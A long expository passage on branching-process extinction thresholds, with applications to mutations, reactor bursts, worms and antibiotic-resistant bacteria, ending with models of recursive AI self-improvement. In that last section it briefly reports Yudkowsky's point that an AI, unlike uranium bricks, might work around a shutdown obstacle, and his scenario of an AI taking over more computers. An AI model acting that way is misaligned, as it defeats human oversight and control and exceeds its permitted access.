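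The mean of the new distribution is f′(q), the slope of the generating function at the smaller root. It is always below one because the curve crosses the diagonal from above there. For Poisson offspring, Roch shows that the lines that die out also have Poisson offspring, with mean mq. For geometric offspring, the mean is 1/m. At m = 2, these means are 0.41 and 0.50. In both cases, raising m makes extinction less likely and, when it happens, quicker.

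We can now apply the earlier subcritical formulas to failed lines. In the running example, a failed line has on average 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 members, including the founder, and lasts about 2.6 generations, including the founder's.

The match also means that more data cannot correct the low estimates of m that come from extinct lines alone. However many extinct lines are recorded from the running example, they look the same as lines from the process with mean 0.75. To tell the two processes apart, an observer has to know how many lines survived.

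### Survival when the mean is just above one

When m is only slightly above one, there is a short formula for the chance of survival, z = 1 − q. We start from f(q) = q and write q as 1 − z. For small z, the generating function near s = 1 is approximately

f(1 − z) ≈ 1 − mz + f″(1)z²/2

Setting this equal to 1 − z gives (m − 1)z = f″(1)z²/2, so

z ≈ 2(m − 1)/f″(1)

The variance formula from earlier gives f″(1) = σ² + m² − m. When m is close to one, m² − m is close to zero, and we can replace f″(1) with σ²:

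survival chance ≈ 2(m − 1)/σ²

| Offspring distribution | m | σ² | Estimate | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Poisson | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.182 | 0.176 |
| Poisson | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.400 | 0.371 |
| Poisson | 2 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.797 |
| Running example | 1.25 | 0.69 | 0.727 | 0.500 |
| Lotka's families | 1.25 | 3.44 | 0.145 | 0.167 |

The estimate is good for Poisson offspring with a mean of 1.1, but far too high for the running example. The whole error there comes from the last step, which replaces f″(1) with the variance. No individual in the example has more than two offspring, so f is quadratic and the expansion above is exact. With f″(1) = 1, the formula gives 2 × 0.25/1 = 0.5, the true value. Using the variance of 0.6875 instead raises the estimate to 0.727.

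The approximation that uses the variance is more accurate for Poisson offspring, partly by luck. At a mean of 1.1, f″(1) is 1.21 and the first formula gives 0.165, which is too low because the expansion leaves out the cubic term. Replacing 1.21 with the variance, 1.1, raises the estimate, which nearly cancels this error.

The estimate also works for the running example's three outcomes if the mean is close enough to one. With probabilities of 0.365, 0.25 and 0.385 for no, one and two offspring, m is 1.02, the estimated chance of survival is 0.053 and the true chance is 0.052.

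### Variance and survival at the same mean

The variance is in the formula's denominator, so a larger variance makes survival less likely. This also holds when the mean is further from one, where the formula is inaccurate. At a mean of 1.25, the true chances of survival in the table fall from 0.50 to 0.37 to 0.17 as the variance rises.

Each additional offspring in a family adds less to the probability of a lasting line than the one before. An individual with k offspring leaves a lasting line with probability 1 − q^k. In the running example this is 0.5 for one offspring, 0.75 for two and 0.875 for three, so each offspring adds half as much as the previous one. If we move offspring from small families to large ones, the mean stays the same, but the probability rises less for the large families than it falls for the small ones.

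The variance does not completely determine the survival chance, though. At a mean of 1.25, the all-or-two distribution has a variance of 0.94 and a survival chance of 0.40. Another distribution with the same mean gives no offspring with probability 0.2, one with probability 0.575 and three with probability 0.225. Its variance is larger, at 1.04, but its survival chance is also higher, at 0.43, because far fewer individuals have no offspring.

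### Haldane's rule for new mutations

The best-known use of the approximation is in Haldane's 1927 work on new mutations. He considered a population of constant size, in which individuals leave one offspring on average, and a mutation whose carriers leave 1 + s, where s is the mutation's selective advantage. As *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* explains, Haldane assumed Poisson offspring and a small s, and found that the mutation escapes extinction with probability about 2s. For other offspring distributions, the probability is about 2s/σ².

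A beneficial mutation that raises the mean number of offspring by 1% has only about a 2% chance of establishing itself when the offspring variance is 1. If the variance is 4, the chance drops to about 0.5%.

The branching process applies only while carriers are rare, but population geneticists often also use 2s for the chance of fixation, the mutation's eventual spread to the whole population. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* treats the chances of early survival and fixation as nearly the same in a large population of constant size, since a beneficial mutation that has become common rarely disappears by chance.

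*Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* (2019) checked the rule by simulation. Each run placed one copy of a beneficial mutation in a population of 250,000 and continued until the mutation disappeared or spread to everyone. Over 200,000 runs for each value of s, the share in which it spread to everyone was close to 2s when s was small and fell below 2s as s grew. The share must eventually fall below 2s because it cannot exceed one, whereas 2s does when s is above a half.

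*Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (2026) points out that a mutation's survival chance can also exceed 2s when the whole population keeps growing. Suppose non-carriers leave 1.01 offspring on average and carriers leave 1% more. The carriers' mean is then about 1.02, and the mutation's survival chance is about 4% for as long as the growth continues.

### Several founders and repeated attempts

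If a process starts with k independent founders, the probability that all their lines die out is q^k, the same as for a population that has grown to k members. In the running example, the lines of ten founders all die out with probability 1 in 1,024, provided that no common cause can end several lines at once.

To have a 99% chance that at least one line survives, we need seven founders in the running example, ten if the offspring distribution is Poisson with the same mean, and 26 with Lotka's distribution. For Haldane's mutation with a 1% advantage, we need about 230 carriers.

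Founders can also come one at a time, each starting when the previous line has ended. Let T be the average number of attempts up to and including the first success. The first attempt always takes place, and with probability q it fails and we are back at the start. So T = 1 + qT, which gives

T = 1/(1 − q)

The average number of attempts is 2 in the running example, 6 with Lotka's distribution and about 51 for the mutation with a 1% advantage. The actual number varies widely, and there is a 37% chance that the mutation fails in all of its first 50 appearances.

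When the process is restarted after each failure, the delay before a successful line begins can be short. In the running example, there is on average one failure before the first success, and a failed line lasts about 2.6 generations, so the average delay is also about 2.6 generations.

### Waiting for a burst in the Godiva reactor

Suppose founders arrive at random times, at an average rate of S per second. Those whose lines survive arrive at an average rate of (1 − q)S per second, so the mean wait for the first surviving line is 1/((1 − q)S) seconds. The wait follows an exponential distribution, so its standard deviation equals its mean.

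Physicists saw such waits in Godiva, a pulsed research reactor at Los Alamos. The founders were stray neutrons, and a line that survived grew into a burst of fissions. *Assembly of Fissionable Material in the Presence of a Weak Neutron Source* (Hansen, 1960) described bursts that were reproducible in size and duration but not in timing. The average wait was about three seconds, some 30,000 times as long as the burst.

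Hansen divided the wait into the time until the first surviving chain starts and the time this chain needs to grow to a burst. He attributed nearly all the variation to the first part. Winter, Cooling and colleagues explain why he could ignore later chains in *Importance of parametric uncertainty in predicting probability distributions for burst wait-times* (2018). The chains grow so fast that a second one contributes very little by the time of the burst unless it starts almost immediately after the first.

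Hansen's model assumes that founders arrive at a constant rate, which was wrong for Godiva. Liu and She (2016) found in *Theoretical Research of Weak Neutron Source Induced Bursts in Fast Neutron Reactor* that the model's predictions differed significantly from the measured waits. With the constants they list, a fixed arrival rate would give an average wait of more than half a minute.

The missing factor was delayed neutrons, which some fission products release seconds after the fission. A chain that dies out can therefore leave behind fission products whose neutrons later start new chains. In Liu and She's calculation, this makes the arrival rate of founders rise about fifteenfold in the first three seconds, so very short waits become rare and the most likely wait is about two seconds. The calculated mean is 3.045 seconds, close to the measured mean of three, and the calculated distribution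 fits the 94 measured waits well.

Other work supports the correction. Xiao (2011) simulated the neutrons that start surviving chains and obtained waiting times that agreed well with experiments on two versions of Godiva and on the Chinese reactor CFBR-II. Winter and colleagues also cite 2014 experiments on another reactor, Caliban, in which the wait again varied significantly between runs under identical conditions.

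### Small numbers of worms in a large population

Biologists took much longer to test Haldane's argument directly. A reactor constantly produces neutrons that can start new chains, but in an animal experiment somebody has to place each founder by hand and then follow its descendants. *An experimental test on the probability of extinction of new genetic variants* (Chelo, Nédli and colleagues, 2013) describes such an experiment with the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long that reproduces mostly by self-fertilisation.

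*Fate of new genes cannot be predicted* (Medical Xpress, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers introduced two or five worms from one inbred line into a population of 1,000 worms from another. When the introduced line was the fitter one, it died out less often with five founders than with two. This is expected if each founder's descendants die out independently with probability q, since all k founders' lines then die out with probability q^k. If q were 0.9, for example, that probability would be 0.81 for two founders and 0.59 for five. Harmful variants also died out more often than beneficial ones.

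The experiment in Chelo's *Experimental determination of invasive fitness in Caenorhabditis elegans* follows the model closely. The invaders carry a gene for a green fluorescent protein, so the experimenter can count them under a microscope. All worms reproduce at the same time, and the experimenter counts them at the same stage of life in every generation. The number of founders is known exactly, whereas in an earlier experiment with a fungus it had to be estimated.

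Many replicates are needed because early extinction is the most common outcome when a few founders have only a modest advantage. Chelo's simulations suggest that 30 replicates are enough to estimate the advantage accurately. With ten, the estimate tends to be too low when the true advantage is below 0.1. The fluorescent protein used as a marker may itself affect how well the worms reproduce, which would introduce error.

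The branching process did not predict what happened to invaders once they became common. In a second set of experiments, which started with more invaders, the invading variant was beneficial when it made up less than about 5% of the population and harmful above that. Selection therefore tended to keep both variants present, so an invading variant that escaped early extinction would not necessarily take over.

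### Lines started by single bacterial cells

Alexander and MacLean (2020), in *Stochastic bacterial population dynamics restrict the establishment of antibiotic resistance*, measured the survival chance of single cells. They used a strain of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* that is resistant to the antibiotic streptomycin. They diluted it so that hundreds of small cultures received an average of less than one to about three cells each. After three days they counted the cultures that had grown.

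Some cultures received no cells and others several, so the share that grew is not itself the survival chance. But the number of cells per culture follows a Poisson distribution. If its mean is N, averaging q^k over the possible numbers of founders gives a failure chance of e^(−N(1−q)), and therefore

chance that a culture grows = 1 − e^(−N(1−q))

Alexander and MacLean used this formula to estimate the chance that a single cell would give rise to a growing culture from the share of cultures that grew. They expressed this chance relative to the chance without the antibiotic.

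The usual measure of resistance is the lowest dose that stops growth in a culture that starts with about 100,000 cells. In two experiments, a single cell's relative chance of producing a growing population was 55% to 73% at a sixteenth of that dose, but only 3% to 5% at an eighth. An eighth of the dose therefore ended the great majority of lines from single cells, though it could not stop a large population. A large population grows if even one of its cells succeeds. If each cell has a 4% chance, the formula gives a 3.9% chance of growth for an average of one founder, 98% for a hundred and practically 100% for 100,000.

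Next they tested whether cells succeed or fail independently. They varied the number of founders about a thousandfold, with 54 cultures at each level, and fitted a single survival chance at each dose. The data did not deviate significantly from the formula at any dose. This is a stricter test than the one with worms, because it checks the shape of the relationship and not only its direction.

Another of their experiments fits this estimate less well. To follow how cell numbers changed over time, they started cultures with about a hundred cells each at an eighth of the inhibitory dose. With a survival chance of 3% to 5% per cell, at least 95% of these cultures should have grown, but only 15 of 60 did. The survival chance falls steeply around this dose, so a small difference in conditions might explain the gap. The 3% to 5% figure is therefore better read as a result for particular conditions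 than as a fixed property of the strain.

The experiments also do not show how much of the outcome is luck. Genetically identical cells can differ in their metabolism or in how strongly they express the resistance gene. If some cells are almost certain to succeed and others almost certain to fail, the formula still holds, with the average chance of success in place of 1 − q. Counting the growing cultures therefore cannot show whether the cells differ in this way or all have the same chance.

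Early failure also happens with antibiotics other than streptomycin. Using a different resistance gene and the antibiotic meropenem, Alexander and MacLean again found that a single cell had about a 5% chance of establishing a population at an eighth of the inhibitory dose. In *Stochastic establishment of β-lactam-resistant Escherichia coli mutants reveals conditions for collective resistance*, Saebelfeld, Das and colleagues (2022) tested four strains of another species against a third antibiotic, in liquid and on agar. Doses well below the inhibitory one substantially reduced a single cell's chance of establishing a population, especially for the most resistant strains.

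In a real infection, the first resistant cell usually appears among many sensitive ones, which can lower or raise its chance of survival. When Alexander and MacLean added a large sensitive population without any antibiotic, the resistant cells no longer established themselves, presumably because the sensitive cells outcompeted them. At an eighth of the inhibitory dose, however, a dense sensitive population raised a resistant cell's chance from near zero to 65%. The researchers suspect that the sensitive cells absorbed some of the antibiotic.

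## Correcting the model when its assumptions fail

In the antibiotic experiments, a resistant cell's chance of founding a population depended on the sensitive cells around it, so the cells did not reproduce independently. Real populations break the model's other assumptions too, and many receive immigrants, which the simple process leaves out. Each of these failures has a corrected model with its own threshold. Using the plain mean number of offspring, m, can therefore predict certain extinction for a population that could survive, or the reverse.

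### Immigration

*Immigration* means that individuals join the population who are not offspring of its members. The size of the next generation becomes

Z(n+1) = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_Z(n) + I(n+1)

where I(n+1) is the number of immigrants, a random number with mean ν (the Greek letter nu). Immigrants reproduce like everybody else. A generation of size zero no longer ends the process, as the lecture-notes chapter *Immigration* points out, because the next arrival starts it again.

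On average, each generation has m times as many members as the one before, plus ν. If m is below one, the mean size settles at the level where these gains and losses balance:

long-run mean size = ν/(1 − m)

If two individuals arrive per generation on average in the subcritical version of the running example, where m = 0.75, the long-run mean population size is 2/0.25 = 8. Starting from nothing, the mean sizes in the first four generations are 2, 3.5, 4.6 and 5.5, with the gap to 8 shrinking by a quarter each generation. The total progeny gives the same long-run mean, since each arrival starts a line of four individuals on average and an average of two lines start per generation.

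The population fluctuates around eight, with a standard deviation of about four if the number of arrivals follows a Poisson distribution. When arrivals are rare, most generations are empty. With one arrival every ten generations, about 77% are empty and the long-run mean is 0.4. In both cases, the population size settles into a stable distribution. A theorem of Heathcote shows that this fails only if enormous groups of immigrants are fairly common.

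An observer who does not know about the arrivals will count them as offspring. In a settled population, each generation is on average as large as the last, so the estimated mean will be close to one, however far below one the true m is. The clearest sign of immigration is a population that reappears after an empty generation. Immigration also shows in a plot of each generation's size against the size of the one before. A generation of k members is followed by one of mk + ν members on average, so the points scatter around a straight line with slope m and intercept ν. If the observer can identify the immigrants, the simplest correction is to count them as parents but not as offspring.

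At m = 1, immigration raises the mean population size by ν per generation, without limit. According to a theorem of Pakes, the population keeps returning to zero if 2ν/σ² is below one, and eventually leaves zero for good if it is above one. The offspring variance σ² is one for Poisson offspring with a mean of one, so the threshold is an average of one arrival every two generations.

If m is above one and immigrants keep arriving, the population is certain to take off eventually, because each immigrant has a chance of starting a line that never dies out. In the running example with one arrival every ten generations, the first such line starts after about 20 generations on average. Seneta proved that the population then grows like a positive multiple of m^n, under the same X log X condition and Heathcote's condition on the arrivals.

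This change is not apparent from the mean size. With one arrival every ten generations, the long-run mean in the running example is only half that of a process with a single founder at generation 0 and no immigration. But immigration prevents permanent extinction, which happens half the time in the single-founder process.

The threshold at one therefore separates populations that need outside arrivals to persist from those that will eventually grow without them, rather than certain extinction from possible survival. Both results assume that the arrivals never stop. If they do stop, a subcritical population goes extinct. Hamza, Jagers and Klebaner (2014), in *On the Establishment, Persistence, and Inevitable Extinction of Populations*, classify immigration from never-ceasing sources as an artifact.

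### Several types of individual

If individuals differ in their offspring distributions and parents pass on some of that difference, a single mean m is not enough, so the corrected model divides individuals into types. Morand (2026), in *Multi-type Galton-Watson processes in dynamical environments*, traces this model to Bartlett, who treated a special case with two types in 1946, and to Kolmogorov and Dmitriev, who gave the general version in 1947.

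A matrix replaces m. The entry in row i and column j is the mean number of type j offspring of a type i individual. Suppose type A leaves 0.7 offspring of type A and 0.5 of type B on average, and type B leaves 0.4 of type A and 0.7 of type B:

| Parent | Type A offspring | Type B offspring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

If we kept only the A offspring of A parents, the line would be subcritical with a mean of 0.7, and the same is true of B. The population can sustain itself only because each type also produces the other.

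To find the growth rate of the whole population, we look for a mix of types that stays the same from one generation to the next. In such a mix every type grows by the same factor λ, an *eigenvalue* of the matrix. For this matrix, the eigenvalues solve

(0.7 − λ)² = 0.5 × 0.4

The solutions are 0.7 ± √0.2, and the larger is about 1.147. The corresponding mix is 47% type A and 53% type B. The average number of offspring per parent in this mix is 0.47 × 1.2 + 0.53 × 1.1, or about 1.147, which matches the larger solution.

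A population that starts with only one type soon approaches this mix:

| Generation | Mean size from one A | Growth factor | Mean size from one B | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.200 | 1.200 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 2 | 1.390 | 1.158 | 1.250 | 1.136 |
| 3 | 1.598 | 1.150 | 1.431 | 1.145 |
| 4 | 1.834 | 1.148 | 1.641 | 1.147 |

The founder's type has a lasting effect on the population's size but not on its growth rate. A line from an A founder stays about 12% larger on average than one from a B founder.

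The largest eigenvalue takes over the role of m in the extinction theorem. Balister states it for processes in which any type can have descendants of every type in all sufficiently late generations. If λ is at most one, extinction is certain, except when every individual has exactly one offspring. If λ is above one, a line may survive whatever type its founder is. The extinction probabilities are the smallest solution of a system of equations, one for each type. If A and B have independent Poisson numbers of each kind of offspring, the chances of survival s_A and s_B satisfy

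s_A = 1 − e^(−0.7 s_A − 0.5 s_B)

s_B = 1 − e^(−0.4 s_A − 0.7 s_B)

The solution is about 26% for an A founder and 23% for a B founder. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) applies the same eigenvalue test to a network of AI laboratories.

When some types cannot produce others, the outcome can depend on the founder's type. Suppose a type A individual has an average of 0.5 offspring, all of type A, while a type B individual has an average of 0.5 offspring of type A and 1.25 of type B. The largest eigenvalue is 1.25, but a line founded by an A is certain to die out because it never contains a B. *Computing total progeny distributions of multi-type Galton–Watson processes* (2026) gives the general rule that the eigenvalue test should be applied only to the types that the founder's descendants can have.

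Hidden types can badly mislead us when we observe only a few generations. Suppose each A leaves three B's on average and each B leaves 0.3 A's. A hundred A's lead to about 300 B's, then 90 A's, 270 B's and 81 A's. We would estimate a mean of 3 from the first step alone, but the largest eigenvalue is √(3 × 0.3), or about 0.95, so the population will die out. Counting newborn sons per grown man was an error of this kind. If we treat boys and men as two types, with two boys per man and half a man per boy, we get the correct eigenvalue of √(2 × 1/2) = 1.

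If prolific parents have unusually prolific offspring, the population probably contains more than one type. This resemblance is the best evidence of hidden types. In the simple process, a parent's number of offspring does not predict how many offspring each of its children will have. The growth factor may also drift in the first few generations while the mix of types settles, as it does in the table. After that, dividing the total number of offspring by the total number of parents gives an estimate of λ, even if the observer cannot tell the types apart.

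### Conditions that vary between generations

A dry summer or a new hospital rule affects a whole generation at once. Suppose m is 2 in a good generation and 0.4 in a bad one, both are equally likely, and each generation's conditions are independent of the last. The average of m is 1.2 and the mean size of generation n is 1.2^n, but extinction is still certain.

This is because, for a given sequence of conditions, the mean population size is the product of the values of m so far. One good and one bad generation together multiply it by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so in a sequence with equal numbers of both, the mean size shrinks by 20% for each pair.

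| Generation | Mean size over all sequences | Mean size with equally many good and bad generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 38 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 9,100 | 0.0038 |
| 100 | 83 million | 0.000014 |

A few very lucky sequences produce the large averages in the middle column. Over 20 generations, only 2.1% of sequences have 15 or more good generations, but these contribute about 90% of the mean.

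To turn the product into a sum, we take logarithms. The average of log m (using natural logarithms) is

(log 2 + log 0.4)/2 = (0.693 − 0.916)/2 = −0.11

By the law of large numbers, the sum of the logarithms falls without limit, so the product tends to zero. Afanasyev, Böinghoff and colleagues (2010), in *Limit theorems for weakly subcritical branching processes in random environment*, show that extinction is then certain. A line alive in generation n was also alive in every earlier generation, so its chance of surviving to generation n cannot exceed the smallest value the product has reached by then, which tends to zero.

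Smith and Wilkinson (1969), in *On Branching Processes in Random Environments*, proved the general theorem for conditions that are independent from one generation to the next. If the average of log m is zero or less, extinction is certain. If it is above zero, survival is possible, provided that generations in which almost nobody reproduces are rare enough. *Criticality for branching processes in random environment* uses the same average to classify processes as subcritical (negative), critical (zero) or supercritical (positive).

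This threshold is stricter than requiring the average of m to exceed one. With values of 2 and 0.4, the average exceeds one if more than 37.5% of generations are good, but survival is possible only if more than about 57% are good, which corresponds to an average above about 1.31. If m is 2 or 0.5 with equal chances, its average is 1.25, the same as in the running example, but the average of log m is zero and every line dies out. In an extreme case, m is 2 in 99% of generations and zero in the rest. Its average is 1.98, but the first generation in which m is zero ends every surviving line, typically within a hundred generations or so.

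Extra founders also improve the chance of survival less than in the simple process, because a bad generation affects all their lines at once. After 50 good and 50 bad generations, a thousand founders have 0.014 living descendants on average.

Such a population can stay large for a long time before it dies out. Afanasyev and colleagues study processes in which the average of log m is negative but the average of m log m is positive, as with values of 2 and 0.4. A line that survives many generations in such a process has typically grown much like a supercritical line at first, then stayed large for a long period while its size followed the product of the values of m, and shrunk again towards the end. Their theorems exclude cases with only two possible values of m, but the same pattern probably holds there. A record of one long-lived population is therefore weak evidence that its average log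 m is positive.

Varying conditions are easy to detect in a large population, where individual luck averages out. With 10,000 parents and the variance of the running example, chance alone changes the ratio of one generation to the last by less than 0.02 in most generations. Swings between 0.4 and 2 must have a common cause. Consider this invented record:

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
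| Individuals | 1,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 1,600 | 640 |

The four ratios average 1.2, although the population has shrunk by 36%. Their logarithms average −0.11, which corresponds to a factor of 0.89 per generation, and 0.89 is the figure to compare with one. In small populations, chance variation in individuals' offspring numbers distorts the logarithms, and if a generation is empty, the logarithm is undefined. *Estimation Problems in Branching Processes with Random Environments* (Dion and Esty, 1979) provides estimators and confidence intervals for both the average of m and the average of log m.

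When both conditions and types vary, a product of matrices replaces the product of means, and its average logarithmic growth rate, the *Lyapunov exponent*, replaces the average of log m. Morand quotes the corresponding theorem, in which extinction is certain if the exponent is negative and survival is possible if it is positive. The theorem requires upper and lower bounds on the matrix entries.

### Crowding

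In a finite habitat, m usually falls as the population grows. *Linking Population-Size-Dependent and Controlled Branching Processes* (2023) defines the *carrying capacity* K as the size below which the population tends to grow and above which it tends to shrink. A Galton–Watson process has no carrying capacity, because its constant m cannot be above one at small sizes and below one at large ones.

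Bauman, Chigansky and Klebaner (2023), in *An approximation of populations on a habitat with large carrying capacity*, discuss several models with this property. In one of them, based on the Ricker model from ecology, crowding stops some individuals from reproducing, and the rest follow a fixed offspring distribution. We can adapt it to the running example by setting

m(z) = 1.25^(1 − z/K)

where z is the current size. With K = 10,000, this gives:

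| Current size | Share that crowding stops from reproducing | m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.247 |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 1.222 |
| 5,000 | 10.6% | 1.118 |
| 10,000 | 20.0% | 1.000 |
| 15,000 | 28.4% | 0.894 |

A line from one founder faces almost the same risks as in the simple process until it has hundreds of members, and by then early extinction is very unlikely. The extinction probability of 1/2 therefore survives the correction, but only as the chance of *early* extinction. Hamza and colleagues give an upper bound for it that holds whenever reproduction falls with population size. The chance that one founder's line dies out before it reaches a given size is at most

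1 − 2(m − 1)/(σ² + m² − m)

where m and σ² are the mean and variance at that size. For a line in the example that has to reach 1,000 members, the bound is 0.545. The simple process, which never has fewer offspring, gives a lower bound of almost exactly 0.5. With several founders, we raise the upper bound to the power of their number.

Lines that escape early extinction grow to near the carrying capacity K in a time proportional to log K. At a growth factor of 1.25, a line takes about 41 generations to multiply 10,000-fold and about 62 to multiply a million-fold, so a habitat a hundred times larger adds only about 21 generations. These are estimates for a typical surviving line, since crowding slows growth near K and chance in the first generations can make the whole rise earlier or later.

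Bauman and colleagues show that crowding turns a difference in size caused by early luck into a delay. In the simple process, an early eightfold lead in size is permanent. With crowding, both populations follow nearly the same curve and level off near K, but the smaller one gets there about nine generations later. The usual approximation starts with the simple process and then switches to a deterministic curve. Bauman and colleagues instead apply a single function to the simple process from the start. They prove that the error of their method shrinks roughly like 1/√K, much faster than the best rate they could find for the older method.

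The simple process is wrong about the distant future. It predicts that half of all lines in the running example last for ever, but with a fixed carrying capacity K every line eventually dies out, because the population fluctuates near K until a long enough run of bad luck ends it. Hamza and colleagues prove that the expected time to extinction grows exponentially with K. For a habitat that can hold millions, this time is so long that extinction hardly matters in practice, but small populations with short generations may be in real danger. So when m is above one at low numbers, a population can establish itself but cannot survive for ever.

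When crowding limits growth, the observed ratio of offspring to parents falls as the population grows. The ratio is close to one near the carrying capacity K, so an estimate from a long record is also close to one, whatever m was at the start. In the Ricker version, the logarithm of the ratio falls linearly with population size, from the logarithm of the original m at size zero to zero at K.

Immigration can produce a similar pattern, because a fixed number of arrivals raises the ratio more in a small population. If the population is crowded, a small remnant of it can regrow without help, but if immigration has been maintaining it, the remnant will die out once the arrivals stop. To tell crowding from immigration, the observer has to count offspring and arrivals separately while numbers are low.

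We can use early data to estimate the chance of establishment, the initial growth rate and roughly how long the rise to capacity will take, but not the capacity K itself. The simple process contains no information about where growth will stop, so one line can level off at a thousand members and another with the same early record at a billion.

When individuals do better in groups, as the resistant bacteria did in the antibiotic, the upper bound on early extinction no longer applies. If m is below one for a lone founder but above one in a large group, small introductions can fail every time while a large one succeeds. The simple process fitted to the small introductions would wrongly predict that the large one must fail too.

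## How models of AI improving AI define their threshold

Researchers who model recursive self-improvement often look for a threshold at one, as in a branching process, but they apply it to different quantities. The four accounts below model the returns on invested effort, small leads in capability, or the efficiency of AI algorithms. None of them counts separate improvements that each lead to a random number of further ones, and their results do not depend on chance.

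### Yudkowsky and the Chicago pile

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how large the returns are when an AI uses its intelligence to improve its intelligence. He introduces the question with the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

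The pile consisted of uranium and graphite bricks. Its multiplication factor, k, is m in the notation used so far. Adding bricks raised k, because a neutron had more chances to hit a uranium atom before it escaped. Fermi had calculated that k would pass one between the 56th and 57th layers, so the team inserted neutron-absorbing cadmium rods as they added layer 57. They then pulled a rod out in steps. After each step but the last, the neutron level rose and levelled off, as a subcritical population with steady immigration does. After the last step, it kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

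At that point k was 1.0006. About 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed neutrons, the kind that affected the waits at Godiva. For prompt neutrons alone, which fission releases at once, k was 0.9946, so a chain of them would have ended after about 185 neutrons on average. The delayed neutrons made the growth possible and kept it slow. With k at 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,160 generations, so two minutes per doubling means roughly a tenth of a second per generation. Yudkowsky notes that if k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second.

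He then describes three scenarios for AI, using k as a metaphor:

- **k below one, the "intelligence fizzle".** Returns diminish so quickly that reinvesting them achieves little. Suppose an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gets back log(w). With w = 1,000 the return is 6.908. Adding this to the original work and investing again gives log(1,006.908), or 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
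- **k slightly above one, the "intelligence combustion".** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while intelligent people reinvested their discoveries. AI joins this process gradually, and the growth rate rises gradually too.
- **Prompt k far above one, the "intelligence explosion".** An AI improves itself by means that pay off quickly, such as rewriting its own software or taking over more computers, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

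Yudkowsky states in a footnote that "No argument by analogy is intended" and that he only wants to start with a simple process. He also notes that uranium bricks do not try to push a cadmium rod back out, whereas an AI might work around an obstacle. In his scenarios, cognitive work multiplies, and k stands loosely for the return on investing it. He gives no method for measuring k in an AI, and describes the scenarios as points on a spectrum that compresses several separate questions into one. A single neutron's chain can die out by chance, but his scenarios do not include this possibility.

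### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev replaces the metaphor with an equation. He measures research capability, x, by how far the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard has fallen. The scale is logarithmic, so a rise of 0.1 in x means that costs are about 10% lower. The "system" is the whole research operation, including its human researchers, and three quantities determine its reproduction number:

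- a, the *recursive gain*, is the proportional increase in research productivity per unit of x if nothing obstructs the use of better AI.
- χ (chi), the *operational closure*, is the share of this gain that gets through testing, training and deployment into the next system. It lies between 0 and 1. A laboratory with many human reviewers can still have a high χ if they work efficiently.
- σ, the *frontier hardening*, is the proportional fall in research productivity per unit of x as the remaining problems become harder. It has nothing to do with the offspring variance σ².

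The reproduction number is

R_AI = χa/σ

Suppose a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2. A rise of 0.01 in x then increases research productivity by 1.5% through better AI but reduces it by 2% because the next problems are harder, so R_AI is 0.75. If the laboratory removes bottlenecks and χ rises to 0.8, the gain from better AI is 2.4% and R_AI is 1.2.

Better AI takes time to affect research, so Burtsev's equation includes a delay τ (tau):

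dx/dt = r × f(x(t)) × e^Φ(x(t−τ))

The left side is the current speed of progress. On the right, r is the baseline productivity of research and f(x) falls as problems become harder. The last factor is the boost from AI, which depends on how capable AI was a time τ ago. Its exponent Φ rises by χa for each unit of x.

To find the threshold, Burtsev follows a small lead. Suppose capability is slightly ahead of its expected path, by an amount ξ (xi), while progress runs at speed v. Then

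dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t−τ)

The first term shrinks the lead, because a laboratory that is ahead faces harder problems. The second enlarges it, because the lead the laboratory had a time τ ago now makes its research more productive. In the long run, the second term outweighs the first and the lead grows if R_AI is above one, while the lead fades if R_AI is below one, even though capability itself keeps rising. In this model, therefore, a small lead is the quantity that multiplies, and the parameters fully determine whether it grows or fades.

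The speed v multiplies both terms, so it doesn't affect which is larger. More researchers or computing power can speed up progress, but they can move R_AI across one only if they also change a, χ or σ. Burtsev therefore regards fast progress as neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification.

The delay limits how fast a lead can grow. If the lead grows at a constant rate λ (lambda), the equation becomes λ + vσ = vχa e^(−λτ). Dividing by vσ gives

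λ/(vσ) + 1 = R_AI e^(−λτ)

As research gets faster, the first term shrinks towards zero, and λ approaches

ln(R_AI)/τ

This has the same form as the growth rate ln m / T of a branching process with a fixed generation time. With R_AI = 2 and a delay of six months, a small lead can double at most once every six months, however many researchers and computers the laboratory adds.

### The return below one and the scenarios

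R_AI need not stay above one. Burtsev assumes that each approach to AI has a capability limit X, and that σ grows without bound as capability nears X. R_AI then falls toward zero, and self-amplification stops when it drops below one, before capability reaches X. A scientific breakthrough can raise X and start another episode of self-amplification, so there could be several over time.

To illustrate, Burtsev sets the present at x = 0 and the limit at 1. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. AGI means broad competence over a chosen set of tasks, and ASI means much better performance on the same tasks. The delay is half a year, and χ rises from 0.5 towards 1 as capability grows. Only the recursive gain a differs between the scenarios. The peak values of R_AI below follow from his formula.

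| Scenario | a | Peak R_AI | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weakly supercritical | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
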